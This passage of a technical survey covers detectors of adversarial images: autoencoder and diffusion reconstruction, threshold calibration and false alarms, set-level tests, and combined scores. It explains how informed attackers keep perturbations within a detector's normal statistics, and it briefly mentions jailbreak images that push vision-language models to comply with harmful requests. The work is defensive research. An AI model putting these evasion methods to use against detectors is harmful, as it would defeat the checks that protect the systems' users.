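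These attacks show that an adversarial example need not lose much structural similarity. Moving the changes into textured areas should also make them harder to detect with a white reference or with natural scene statistics, since both respond most to noise in smooth areas. But neither Hameed and György nor Clements and Lao tested their attacks against a detector.

High SSIM also doesn't make an image's other statistics normal, so a PCA detector could still easily catch an attack that preserves SSIM. The noise in the textured patch left an SSIM of 0.98, but noise of that size spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image would stand out clearly in the tail components. SSIM divides the change by the variance within one patch, while whitening divides it by the variance across many benign images, which can be tiny along those components even when the variance within the patch is large.

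To evade a quality-based detector reliably, an attacker would have to target its features. Wang and colleagues showed in 2004 that SSIM is easy to target. Starting from a noisy image with an SSIM of 0.30, they used the gradient of SSIM to raise the score to 0.93 and to lower it to −0.54, while holding the mean squared error at 2,500.

Yang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that their features must reveal an attack, but the argument does not cover an attacker who targets the features. They prove that the features change by at least the combined change in two of them, the amount of fine detail and the variety of edge strengths. If the attacker holds those two constant, the guaranteed minimum is zero. Neither they nor Kherchouche and colleagues report an attack aimed at their own features. Researchers have already attacked quality scores that come from neural networks, and *SEGA* (2025)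 describes one such attack that doesn't require access to the target network.

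## Comparing an input with its learned reconstruction

An autoencoder can supply the missing reference image by rebuilding the input. Its encoder $e$ compresses an image into a list of numbers, called the latent code, and its decoder $d$ rebuilds the image from that code. The defender trains both on benign images to minimize the squared difference between each image $x$ and its reconstruction $R(x) = d(e(x))$. PCA reconstruction is the special case in which the encoder and decoder are both linear.

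*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error, the size of $x - R(x)$, to estimate how far an image lies from the manifold of benign images. The autoencoder learns the patterns that occur in benign images, so it should reproduce a new benign image almost unchanged. An adversarial perturbation is not one of these patterns, so the decoder should leave out at least part of it, making the error larger.

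### Too weak or too strong

Let $r = x - R(x)$ be the part of a benign image that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ and the autoencoder reproduces a fraction β of it, so that $R(x+\delta) = R(x) + \beta\delta$. The difference between the attacked image and its reconstruction is then

$$(x+\delta) - R(x+\delta) = r + (1-\beta)\delta.$$

If $r$ and $\delta$ are unrelated, the squared error rises from $\lVert r\rVert^2$ to about $\lVert r\rVert^2 + (1-\beta)^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. The detector works if the added term is large compared with the variation in $\lVert r\rVert^2$ between benign images.

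An autoencoder with too little capacity reconstructs benign images poorly, so $\lVert r\rVert^2$ is large and varies a lot. A benign photo of a truck from an odd angle can then have a higher error than an adversarial version of an ordinary truck photo. An autoencoder with too much capacity reproduces the perturbation along with the image. At β = 0.9, only 1% of the perturbation's squared length remains in the error. Training on benign images makes $r$ small but doesn't directly keep β low, so improving the reconstruction can make detection less accurate.

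### Pixels, features and predictions

A detector can compare an image with its reconstruction by their pixels, their features or the classifier's predictions for them. To compare pixels, Meng and Chen used both the $L_1$ norm, which adds up the absolute differences, and the $L_2$ norm, which gives more weight to the largest differences.

SSIM is another way to compare pixels, and in theory it suits reconstructions well. Autoencoders mostly lose fine detail, so most of the benign error comes from textured areas, where SSIM penalizes errors less. For example, an image might be half clear sky and half gravel, with local variances of 10 and 2,000, and the autoencoder might rebuild the sky exactly but lose a tenth of the gravel's variance. If an attacker adds noise with a variance of 64 and the autoencoder removes all of it, the mean squared error rises from 100 to 164. The average SSIM falls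 from 0.97 to 0.74, which is about ten times as far from a perfect score of 1. Camera noise would have the same effect, though, and none of the detectors below uses SSIM as its detection score.

To compare features, the detector runs both images through a neural network and measures the distance between their hidden-layer outputs. This distance can reflect differences in what the images show without being affected by small differences in texture.

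Comparing predictions helps when the pixel error is small. Meng and Chen noticed that an adversarial example and its reconstruction can look alike but get very different class probabilities. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two lists of probabilities and $M$ is their average, the detection score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P\,\Vert\,M) + \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,M), \qquad \text{KL}(P\,\Vert\,M) = \sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{M_i}.$$

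The score is zero when the predictions are identical. Softmax can also turn different class scores into nearly identical predictions. With two classes, margins of 20 and 10 both give a probability of almost exactly 1. Meng and Chen therefore divided the class scores by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax. With $T = 10$, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.73.

MagNet also repairs the images its detectors accept. It sends the classifier a reconstruction of each one, which should remove perturbations too small to detect. But *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) defeated the whole system with only slightly larger changes than usual. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that attackers could get past MagNet without knowing about it, using attacks that limit the sum of the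 absolute pixel changes.

### A small autoencoder with two scores

*Nowhere to Hide* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) presents a lightweight detector called AEAE, which combines pixel error with a comparison of the predictions for the input and its reconstruction. Its autoencoder has only three convolutional layers. An isolation forest, a set of random decision trees that finds unusual points, learns from 400 benign images which pairs of scores are normal. Neither the autoencoder nor the forest needs adversarial examples for training.

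On CIFAR-10, the average squared error for benign images was 0.00051 per pixel value. The third column of the table shows each attack's squared change relative to this error. This is the most the attack could add to the error if the autoencoder removed the whole perturbation and the perturbation was unrelated to $r$.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Average $L_2$ size | Squared change relative to benign error | True positive rate |
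|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 5.405 | 19 times | 100% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 3.804 | 9 times | 100% |
| DeepFool | 0.232 | 0.03 times | 83.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, highest confidence setting | 0.157 | 0.02 times | 84.4% |

Pixel error is very unlikely to reveal the last two attacks, because the perturbation is tiny compared with the autoencoder's usual reconstruction error. Liu and colleagues' plots are consistent with this. PGD examples had much higher pixel errors than benign images, but the classifier's predictions before and after reconstruction were about as close as they were for benign images. Carlini-Wagner examples had normal pixel errors, but their predictions usually changed more after reconstruction.

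Comparing the predictions for an input and its reconstruction works best on adversarial examples near a decision boundary, as do the (k,p) point and PERT. Reconstruction removes enough of a Carlini-Wagner perturbation to move the image back across the boundary. A PGD example lies further past the boundary, so it can keep its wrong label after reconstruction.

AEAE's true positive rate averaged 93.95% over 14 attack settings, and it flagged about 10% of benign images. The FGSM, BIM and PGD attacks had budgets of at least 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255, but in a separate comparison AEAE also caught all of their examples at 8/255. MagNet caught at most 3.1% of those examples, but it flagged only 0.77% of benign images, so the two detectors were not compared at the same false positive rate.

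Detection was much harder on ImageNet, where the average true positive rate was 81.64%. The test included 50 benign images, so the reported precision (the share of flagged images that were adversarial) implies 14 false alarms for most attacks and 23 for Carlini-Wagner, or 28% and 46% of the benign images. Liu and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector.

### Rebuilding the predicted class

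An ordinary autoencoder doesn't use the classifier's label, so it can reconstruct a panda well even when the classifier labels it a gibbon. A class-conditional decoder also receives information about the predicted class. If the classifier mislabels the panda as a gibbon, the decoder should produce something more like a gibbon, and comparing that with the input should reveal the mismatch.

Hendrycks and Gimpel tried an early version of this comparison on MNIST in the appendix to their PCA paper. They attached a decoder to a digit classifier and passed the image through a bottleneck of only ten units, which also received the classifier's logits (the class scores before softmax). The average difference between an image and its reconstruction separated adversarial from benign digits with an AUROC of 96.2%. Their iterative attack penalized the size of the change much more strongly than in their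 PCA tests, but it did not target the decoder.

Capsule networks can use the predicted class more directly. A capsule is a group of units that together describe one object or part, and the last layer has one capsule per class. Each of these capsules indicates whether its class is present and how it appears, such as a digit's slant. Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, reconstructed each image from the predicted class's capsule alone and flagged the image if its $L_2$ distance from the reconstruction was too large.

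In a larger study, *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) compared this capsule network with two convolutional networks. One rebuilt the image from only the hidden units belonging to the predicted class, and the other from the whole last hidden layer. They set each threshold so that 5% of benign validation images exceeded it.

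All three networks caught every successful PGD example on MNIST. Using the predicted class helped against the Carlini-Wagner attack. When the attack aimed for a particular wrong digit, 47% of attempts fooled the ordinary convolutional network without being detected, compared with 8% for the class-conditional network and 2% for the capsule network. On SVHN, whose house numbers have colour and backgrounds, 90% of these attempts fooled the capsule network without being detected.

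Qin and colleagues blamed the $L_2$ distance, which is a poor guide to visual similarity in complex colour images. They also doubted that the method would work on ImageNet, because a description of the main object doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the background.

### Attacks that keep the reconstruction close

Qin and colleagues then designed an attack against their own detector. It searches for a change within the budget that produces the wrong label and keeps the image close to its reconstruction. The table shows the results for the capsule network when the attack targeted a particular wrong class. "Undetected" is the share of all attempts that produced that class and evaded detection.

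| Dataset | PGD: succeeded | PGD: undetected | Reconstructive attack: succeeded | Reconstructive attack: undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 86% | 0% | 50.7% | 33.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 55% | 10% | 53.7% | 29.8% |
| SVHN | 84% | 46% | 82.0% | 79.2% |

On MNIST, the extra requirement made the attack succeed much less often, but two-thirds of the successful adversarial examples evaded the detector. On SVHN, the requirement hardly affected the success rate, and the detector flagged only about 3% of the successful examples, less than the 5% of benign images its threshold was set to flag. The two convolutional networks were easier to evade on all three datasets.

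Qin and colleagues argued that some of these failures should not count against the detector. Many of the undetected images for the capsule network looked like the target class, so a person might have given them the same label. On Fashion-MNIST, attacks could turn an ankle boot into a sandal or a sneaker, but mostly failed with other classes. If an attacker has to make the image look like a sandal to get the label "sandal", the network is using much the same evidence as a person.

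The argument is reasonable for some of the images, but Qin and colleagues did not measure how many it applies to. They showed randomly chosen examples, did not ask people to label them, and acknowledged that some still looked like the original class. The budgets were also large, at 0.3 on MNIST and about 25/255 on SVHN, which lets an attacker change an image more than the usual 8/255 does.

### Semantic conflict

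Because pixel distance is a weak measure, a detector can learn a better one. ContraNet, a detector in *MixDefense* (2021), rebuilds the image from its predicted label and then uses a trained network to check whether the two images show the same thing. A small perturbation should leave the true content visible, so that it conflicts with the wrong label. In principle, smaller perturbations are therefore easier to detect, whereas with pixel error they are harder.

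*Robust Adversarial Example Detection Algorithm Based on High-Level Feature Differences* (2025) also looks for a semantic conflict, but without a reconstruction. Its detector, HFD, picks a random training image with the same predicted label as the input. A small network then checks whether the two images' features from the classifier's last convolutional layer match. The idea is that an adversarial example's features still contain traces of its original class, so they should differ from those of a real image of the predicted class.

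The researchers trained HFD on BIM examples with a budget of 4/255 and tested it on ImageNet, using four classifiers, four attacks and three budgets. Accuracy was above 89% in all 48 combinations. HFD also remained accurate on images degraded before the attack. Gaussian noise lowered the accuracy of another detector, based on fine pixel statistics, by more than 47 percentage points, but changed HFD's by less than one.

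Accuracy alone doesn't show how many false alarms HFD would raise. Half of the test images were adversarial, so at 89% accuracy the false positive rate and the share of missed attacks add up to 22%, but the split between them is unknown. The researchers left attacks that target HFD itself to future work and warned that its comparison network could be vulnerable to them.

### Repair and detection

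A reconstruction can also replace the attacked image. In *SSIM-Based Autoencoder Modeling to Defeat Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2024) used this approach to protect traffic sign detectors. Their autoencoder learns to reconstruct signs without the adversarial patches placed on them. The training objective, which includes SSIM, rewards reconstructions that resemble the clean original. During training, a second procedure keeps generating new patches for the autoencoder to remove.

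This system repairs images but does not detect attacks. It computes SSIM only during training, when the clean original is available. When the paper says that the system could "detect 91.56% of the attacks", it is reporting how well the object detector YOLOv8 found the signs after repair. The figure is the mean average precision, which combines how many objects a system finds with how many of its detections are correct. Before the repair, one kind of patch had reduced it from 98.88% to 26.55%.

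The repair worsens results on clean images, because the system rebuilds every input. With YOLOv8, the loss was at most 0.35 percentage points. With Faster-RCNN, another object detector, precision on clean stop signs from one dataset fell from 96.05% to 88.60%. A separate detection step could avoid most of this loss by sending only suspicious images for repair.

DiffDefense, from Silva, Seidenari and Del Bimbo (2023), does both. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. If $G(z)$ is the image that the model makes from noise $z$, DiffDefense looks for the noise whose image comes closest to the input $x'$:

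$$\hat z = \arg\min_z \lVert G(z) - x'\rVert.$$

The model has learned to generate only clean digits, so the reconstruction $G(\hat z)$ should be closer to the original digit than to the attacked one. Feeding this reconstruction to the classifier raised accuracy under PGD on MNIST from 5.81% to 95.94%, while accuracy on clean digits fell by only 0.08 percentage points.

Silva and colleagues detected adversarial examples by measuring how much error remained after a fixed number of search steps. The AUROC was at least 99% for FGSM, PGD, a version of PGD for randomised defences, AutoAttack, and Square Attack, which needs only the classifier's output probabilities. They plotted DeepFool and Elastic Net separately, and their wording implies that detection scored lower on these two. Both attacks look for small changes, and AEAE's pixel error is also weaker against such attacks.

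The number of search steps probably acts much like an autoencoder's capacity. With too few steps, the search reconstructs even benign digits incorrectly, while a long search might begin to reproduce the perturbation. The experiments covered only MNIST and a similar set of handwritten Japanese characters, mostly with a very large perturbation budget of 0.3, and no attack targeted the reconstruction.

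### Detectors of AI-generated images

Researchers have tested reconstruction error more severely in a different task, telling AI-generated images from real photographs. Detectors for this task rely on a generator reconstructing its own images more accurately than real ones, so a low error suggests that an image is AI-generated.

Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, attacked three such detectors on images from four generators. One of them, DIRE, gives a classifier the pixel differences between an image and its diffusion reconstruction. Another, AEROBLADE, reconstructs the image with the generator's autoencoder alone, then applies a threshold to the distance between the two images' neural network features. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and full knowledge of the detector, the attacks reduced accuracy to nearly 0% in every case. Attackers who knew neither the detection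 method nor its training data still reduced average accuracy to about 50%, which is chance.

Half of the images were real, so an accuracy near zero means that the attack made AEROBLADE mistake real images for generated ones and generated images for real ones. To make a photograph look generated to AEROBLADE, the attacker has to lower the photograph's reconstruction error. An attacker would also have to lower the reconstruction error of an adversarial example to hide it from a reconstruction detector.

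*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* tested only attacks that raise the reconstruction error of generated images so that they pass as real. A perturbation budget of 3/255 or 4/255 generally reduced the detectors to chance performance or below. Against an adversarial-example detector, raising the error would cause false alarms but would not hide an attack.

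Jiang and colleagues attributed the problem to the reconstruction differences being small. In DIRE, the perturbation typically changed these differences by about 90% of their original size, enough to obscure the signal. Training DIRE on attacked images didn't help, and its accuracy under attack was at most 3.4%. After the same kind of training, a third detector, which measures the error in a compressed latent space, reached an accuracy between 23.1% and 90.3%, depending on the generator.

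*Robustness in AI-Generated Detection* (2025) had concluded, more favourably, that diffusion reconstruction resists attackers with full knowledge of the model and makes detectors more robust. Differences in the strength of the attacks may explain part of the disagreement. A diffusion reconstruction takes many steps, and computing gradients through all of them normally needs a lot of memory. Jiang and colleagues used a method that avoids this, so their attack could target the complete reconstruction.

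## Thresholds, false alarms and combined scores

To aim for a particular false positive rate, the defender computes the score for $n$ benign images and uses the $k$-th largest value as the threshold $\tau$. If the next benign image comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. In $k$ of those places it is above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is

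$$P\big(s(x)>\tau\big)=\frac{k}{n+1}.$$

With 999 images and $k=10$, the false positive rate averages 1% over all the sets of benign images that the defender might have collected. This holds for any score without ties, whatever its distribution. The rate for one particular threshold typically differs from 1% by about 0.3 percentage points. With 99 images and $k=1$, the average is still 1%, but the typical difference is about one percentage point. An average false positive rate of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 images.

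Detectors can miss their false-alarm targets by much more than this. In the comparison by Aldahdooh and colleagues, feature squeezing came close to its 5% target, flagging between 5.1% and 5.3% of benign images. MagNet had the same target on three datasets but flagged less than 1%. SFAD, which combines several signals from the hidden layers, had a target of 10% but flagged 16.4% on Tiny-ImageNet.

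### When benign images change

The formula fails when new benign images differ from the ones used to set the threshold. Suppose a defender calibrates a tail-variance detector on one camera, then installs another that adds noise with a standard deviation of 2/255. Along a component with $\lambda = 0.0001$, the whitened variance rises from 1 to 1.6. The same formula predicted 1.6 for Hendrycks and Gimpel's iterative attack on CIFAR-10. A threshold on this variance could not both accept the new camera's images and catch that attack.

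A modest upward shift in benign scores can greatly increase the false positive rate. If benign scores are normally distributed, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average gives a false positive rate of 1%. Raising every score by one standard deviation increases the rate to 9%, and raising it by two increases it to 37%.

JPEG compression discards fine detail, which can lower the tail variance. False alarms then become rarer, but an attacker can also change the image more before its score crosses the threshold, so a drop in alarms may mean that the detector has become less sensitive.

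The false alarm rate of a detector can vary widely with the benign data. Aldahdooh and colleagues' detector, which uses natural scene statistics, flagged 0.5% of benign images on SVHN, 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 21.8% on Tiny-ImageNet. They attributed the Tiny-ImageNet rate to the many noisy images in that dataset. The detector caught only 19.7% of the Tiny-ImageNet examples from one version of PGD, so it flagged benign images more often than these adversarial ones.

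A low overall false positive rate can hide a high rate on a rare class. If 1% of a system's benign images show motorcycles, a detector could reject every motorcycle and still have an overall false positive rate of 1%. Separate thresholds for each class would help, but setting each one for a 1% rate takes at least 99 benign images of that class. The detector would also have to choose the threshold by the predicted class, so an attacker who can choose which wrong class the model predicts could aim for the one with the most lenient threshold.

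Defenders can correct for gradual changes by recalibrating on recent images, but they need to know that those images are benign. Otherwise, attackers could raise the threshold by submitting many images with high scores.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It correctly flags 90 attacks but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 benign inputs, so less than 1% of its 10,089 flags are correct.

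In general, if a share $\pi$ of the inputs is adversarial and the true and false positive rates are $T$ and $F$, the share of flags that are right is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+(1-\pi)F}.$$

On a test set that is half adversarial, the same detector has a precision of 98.9%, but only because attacks are 5,000 times as common as in the first example. For half of the flags in the first example to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.009%. Setting a threshold that strict takes more than 11,000 benign images, and the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000.

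Whether the false alarms matter depends on what the system does with a flagged input. If a person spends one minute checking each one, finding the 90 attacks takes 168 hours. If the system only asks the user to take another photograph, a false alarm for 1% of users may be acceptable.

The AUROC does not reflect this problem because it is the same whether attacks make up half of the inputs or one in 10,000. A detector with an AUROC of 99% can still raise mostly false alarms. If its benign and adversarial scores follow two bell curves of equal width, it catches 83% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 33% at 0.01%. Among the million inputs, the stricter threshold would give 33 correct flags and 100 false ones.

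Rojas (2025), in *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, partly addressed this by counting only the area under the curve up to a false positive rate of 20%. A perfect detector scores 0.2 and a random one 0.02. This excludes the most impractical thresholds, but a rate of 20% would still mean almost 200,000 false alarms in the example. A detector that caught no attacks at false positive rates up to 1% and all of them at higher rates would score 0.19, close to perfect.

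A true positive rate at a stated low false positive rate is more useful, because a reader can put both numbers into the precision formula. For example, Carlini and Wagner found that two detectors based on trained networks had to flag 40% of benign CIFAR-10 images to catch 70% of attacks. Among the million inputs, those rates would produce 70 correct flags and almost 400,000 false ones.

### Testing a set of images

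A set-level detector can use a two-sample test, which compares a reference set $X$ of benign images with a batch $Y$ of new ones and asks whether both come from the same distribution. It needs a statistic $T(X,Y)$ that measures how different the sets are, and a permutation test can supply the threshold:

1. The defender computes $T$ for the real sets.
2. The defender pools all the images, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and computes $T$ again, many times over.
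3. The defender flags the batch if the real value is higher than 95% of the random ones.

If the batch is benign, the real split is just one more random split, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

The traditional statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With a function $\kappa$ that measures the similarity of two images,

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[\kappa(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[\kappa(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(x,y)],$$

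where $x$ and $x'$ are benign and $y$ and $y'$ come from the batch. It is zero if images are as similar across the two sets as within them. Carlini and Wagner found in 2017 that MMD failed to reveal their attack even with 100 images. A newer version, which compares the classifier's features, had a detection rate of 91% for batches of 100 adversarial images in *USAD*, but 59% for batches of 20.

*USAD* argues that MMD mainly detects a shift in the average, whereas attacks also change the spread, so it replaces MMD with two other statistics. The variance discrepancy compares how widely the features spread in each set. The covariance discrepancy adds random noise to each image 200 times, records how the image's features vary together, and compares these patterns between the sets. It responds to images near a decision boundary, much as PERT does. The combined statistic is $t^\top\Sigma^{-1}t$,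 where $t$ is the vector of the two values and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix on benign batches. This has the same form as a squared Mahalanobis distance.

The table shows the share of fully adversarial batches that each statistic detected on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and a false-alarm limit of 5%. The adaptive version of PGD was also designed to lower the statistic being tested.

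| Statistic | PGD, 10 images | Adaptive PGD, 10 images | Adaptive PGD, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance discrepancy | 100% | 18.6% | 61.4% |
| Covariance discrepancy | 48.6% | 38.8% | 91.4% |
| Both combined (USAD) | 100% | 81.8% | 100% |

The best of four MMD tests detected 75.2% of the batches of 10 ordinary PGD images. USAD is clearly better at this task, but the task assumes that every image in the batch is adversarial.

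Detection gets much harder when attacks are mixed with ordinary traffic. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 1,000 images per batch, USAD flagged 96.1% of batches when a tenth of the images were adversarial, 39.6% when a twentieth were, and 6.7% when a hundredth were. The last figure is barely above the false-alarm limit. In the example with 100 attacks among a million inputs, only about one in ten batches of 1,000 would contain an attack.

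Increasing the batch size has diminishing returns. With $n$ reference images and $m$ new ones, the amount of evidence depends on $nm/(n+m)$, which can never exceed $n$. These tests used 100 reference images, so enlarging the batch from 50 to 1,000 images raised this number only from 33 to 91. If the share of attacks in the batch halves, the test needs about four times as much evidence to keep the same detection rate.

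The false-alarm guarantee covers only batches from the same distribution as the reference set, a weakness it shares with thresholds for single images. *USAD* tested this with CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images meant to resemble CIFAR-10. The variance discrepancy flagged 9.8% of these benign batches and the covariance discrepancy 7.8%, instead of 5%. With thresholds set to flag 1% of the benign batches, both statistics still detected more than 99% of PGD batches. The paper suggests building tolerance for such shifts into the test, but CIFAR-10.1 is a mild change compared with a new camera or heavy compression.

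A set-level test suits images that belong together. In a small test on 65 video clips of 40 frames each, USAD detected 81.5% of attacks. If the images in a flagged batch are unrelated, USAD can rank them by how much each contributed to the statistic, but the false-alarm guarantee does not cover the ranking.

### Votes and trained combinations

For single images, the defender can instead combine several scores. Requiring every detector to flag an input, as in Li and Li's cascade, reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. If a second detector had the same rates as the first and made independent errors, the pair would raise about 100 false alarms on the million inputs instead of 9,999, and would catch 81 of the 100 attacks.

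A majority vote can improve both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Suppose five detectors each have a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 5%, with independent errors. Their majority vote flags 84% of attacks and only 0.12% of benign images. But if all five make the same mistakes, the vote is no better than one detector. Real detectors share some of their errors. For instance, a noisy photograph can raise the tail variance, the reconstruction error and the natural scene statistics together.

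A trained classifier can weight the scores instead of counting votes, as Feinman and colleagues did when they combined density and uncertainty with logistic regression. It can also learn that two scores are suspicious only in combination. But it usually needs adversarial examples for training, and its weights reflect the attacks that produced them. USAD avoids this by weighting its statistics according to how they vary on benign data.

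Adding an uninformative score can reduce detection because it adds noise. Adding MMD to USAD lowered its detection rate from 76.9% to 61.1% at a budget of 1/255. In another test, where four-fifths of each batch was benign, the variance discrepancy alone detected 77.8% of the batches, while the combination detected 35.0%.

### FeatureLens and 51 image features

FeatureLens takes the trained approach furthest, using 51 numbers computed from the image alone. Yang and colleagues passed them to three small classifiers: a support vector machine, a neural network with two hidden layers and a set of decision trees. The features for coarse and fine detail and for edge direction influenced the trees most. Removing the 14 least influential features still reduced performance by about 5%, so features that matter little individually seem to matter in combination.

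In tests on unfamiliar attacks and on a mixture of all four attacks, the support vector machine had an average accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 95.2% for the decision trees, and its threshold worked better on attacks it had not seen. The trees ranked the images better, with an AUROC above 99% compared with 98.5%, and Yang and colleagues called them the best overall.

On jailbreak images, which make vision-language models comply with harmful requests, the detector reached an accuracy of 86.8% and an AUROC of 93.0% at a budget of 16/255. Half of the test images were benign, so the false positive rate and the share of missed attacks add up to 26.4%. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, the detector would catch only about 41% of the jailbreak images at a false positive rate of 1%. The test set had only about 100 benign images for each budget, too few to measure a 1% false positive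 rate with any precision.

### Head-to-head comparisons

The broadest comparison is still from 2021, when Aldahdooh and colleagues ran eight detectors in the same software on four datasets. They included detectors from earlier sections as well as DNR, which rejects an image if classifiers trained on the hidden layers are not confident about it, and NIC, which learns what is normal within each layer and between successive layers. The table gives averages for CIFAR-10. "Direct" attacks used the defended classifier's gradients, "transferred" attacks used the gradients of a similar classifier, and black-box attacks used no gradients. None of the attacks targeted the detectors.

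| Detector | False positives | Direct | Transferred | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and uncertainty | 3.9% | 46.3% | 26.0% | 33.5% |
| LID | 10.0% | 67.1% | 30.4% | 88.8% |
| Natural scene statistics | 6.6% | 47.9% | 46.8% | 22.8% |
| Feature squeezing | 5.1% | 43.9% | 44.5% | 47.9% |
| MagNet (detector only) | 0.8% | 10.1% | 13.8% | 24.5% |
| DNR | 10.0% | 27.2% | 29.3% | 45.5% |
| SFAD | 10.9% | 51.7% | 65.5% | 93.0% |
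| NIC | 10.1% | 78.7% | – | 58.2% |

The false positive rates differ by a factor of 14, so the true positive rates are not directly comparable. The false positive rates for the density and uncertainty detector and for LID come from the direct attacks, and they varied with the attack used to generate the training examples. NIC had the highest true positive rate against direct attacks, while SFAD had the highest against black-box attacks.

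Detection rates also varied widely around these averages, depending on the attack. The detector based on density and uncertainty caught 99.9% of PGD examples with an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255 but 0.1% of those with an $L_2$ budget of 0.3125. LID caught 94.4% of direct PGD examples at 8/255 but 2.8% of the transferred ones, which an attacker can make with less knowledge of the classifier.

Recent comparisons use fewer detectors but newer networks. Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain*, tested detectors on three datasets and three networks. They introduced U-CAN, which trains small extra networks to separate the classes more clearly in the hidden layers before another detector examines the features. Against PGD with a budget of 16/255, U-CAN raised DNR's average F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate, from 78.8% to 95.5%.

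If half of the images are adversarial, a detector that flags every image has an F1 score of 66.7%. More than half of DNR's scores without U-CAN at this budget were within one percentage point of that. Feature squeezing scored 98.8% against the Carlini-Wagner attack on one network and 2.7% on another, with the same ImageNet images. Mizrahi and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 score for each test, which a deployed detector could not do without examples of the attack. A score of 2.7% is therefore possible only if none of the thresholds they tried flagged every image. Raising feature squeezing's two lowest scores to 66.7% would increase its average for this attack from 64.8% to 78.1%, closer to the 85.8% for U-CAN with a nearest-neighbour detector.

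Rojas compared LID and Mahalanobis distance with a detector that needs no adversarial examples. Ten small "student" networks learn to reproduce the features of a larger "teacher" network on clean images, and the score rises when their outputs differ from the teacher's or from one another. Against PGD attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, this method did slightly better than Mahalanobis distance on MNIST and SVHN, but worse on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

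Rojas then let the attacker target both the classifier and the detector, with a budget of 0.1 and a false positive rate of 10%. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the attack had a high success rate against every detector. On SVHN, it succeeded about 20% of the time against the student networks and almost always against the other detectors. On MNIST, it failed against all of them, but the usual budget for that dataset is 0.3. The attack also took only 20 steps from a single starting point, so the SVHN result may be partly due to a weak search.

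### Several weak detectors against one attacker

A common argument for combining detectors is that an attacker would have to evade all of them with the same image. With fixed thresholds, adding a detector that can reject images on its own never makes evasion easier, because it can only reduce the number of images accepted. But it also adds false alarms. To keep the overall false positive rate at 1% with five independent detectors, the defender has to set each one to 0.2%. If the scores follow a bell curve, this raises each threshold from 2.33 to 2.88 standard deviations above the average, which makes each detector easier to evade on its own.

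The argument works best for scores that fail in opposite ways. Tail variance and pixel reconstruction error tend to miss small perturbations. Scores that measure closeness to a decision boundary miss images that a larger perturbation has pushed well past the boundary. To evade both kinds, an attacker needs a perturbation small enough for the first and large enough for the second, which may not exist. But an attacker who keeps the perturbation within the leading principal components can enlarge it without raising the tail variance.

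Detectors that combine different signals can still fail. SFAD combines confidence, uncertainty and disagreement between classifiers, but in tests by Aldahdooh and colleagues it caught only 10.95% of the adversarial CIFAR-10 examples made by PGD with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. Its false positive rate was 10.9%, so it did no better than chance. *USAD* cites a theoretical result that detecting individual adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly, and this applies to combined detectors too.

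In USAD's experiments, combining the two statistics helped much more against one adaptive attack than against another. Against adaptive PGD, the combination detected 81.8% of batches of 10, far more than either statistic alone. The second attack, based on Carlini and Wagner's, made much smaller changes, with an average $L_2$ size of 0.072. The combination detected 44.8% of batches of 50 from this attack, hardly more than the 41.5% for the covariance discrepancy alone. The paper notes that a recent per-input detector caught none of the images from the same kind of attack. This is an advantage for USAD, but it judged 50 adversarial images at once instead of one.

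## Why an informed attacker can stay within normal statistics

Scores based on principal components, Bayesian uncertainty and reconstruction error have all failed against attackers who took them into account, and combining scores only partly solves the problem. These scores fail because each reduces thousands of pixel values to one number, and an attacker who knows how it is computed only has to keep that number within its normal range.

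### Directions that a score leaves free

An attacker can change a CIFAR-10 image in 3,072 independent directions, one for each pixel value. The tail variance that Hendrycks and Gimpel used on this dataset depends only on the last 573 principal components, so an attacker can change the image along the other 2,499 without affecting it.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how much a restriction of this kind costs an attacker. Suppose the true class leads the next one by a margin $b$, and $w$ is the gradient of that margin. For a linear classifier, the smallest change that removes the lead has an $L_2$ size of $b/\lVert w\rVert$. An attacker confined to a subspace can use only the part of $w$ that lies inside it. A random subspace with $m$ of the $d$ dimensions contains, on average, a share $m/d$ of the squared length of $w$, so the smallest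 change grows by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{d/m}.$$

An attacker confined to 2,499 of the 3,072 dimensions needs a change 1.11 times as large as an unrestricted attacker does. Even an attacker confined to 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as large. Fawzi and colleagues extended the result to decision boundaries that curve only slightly, and the formula closely matched their measurements on deep networks.

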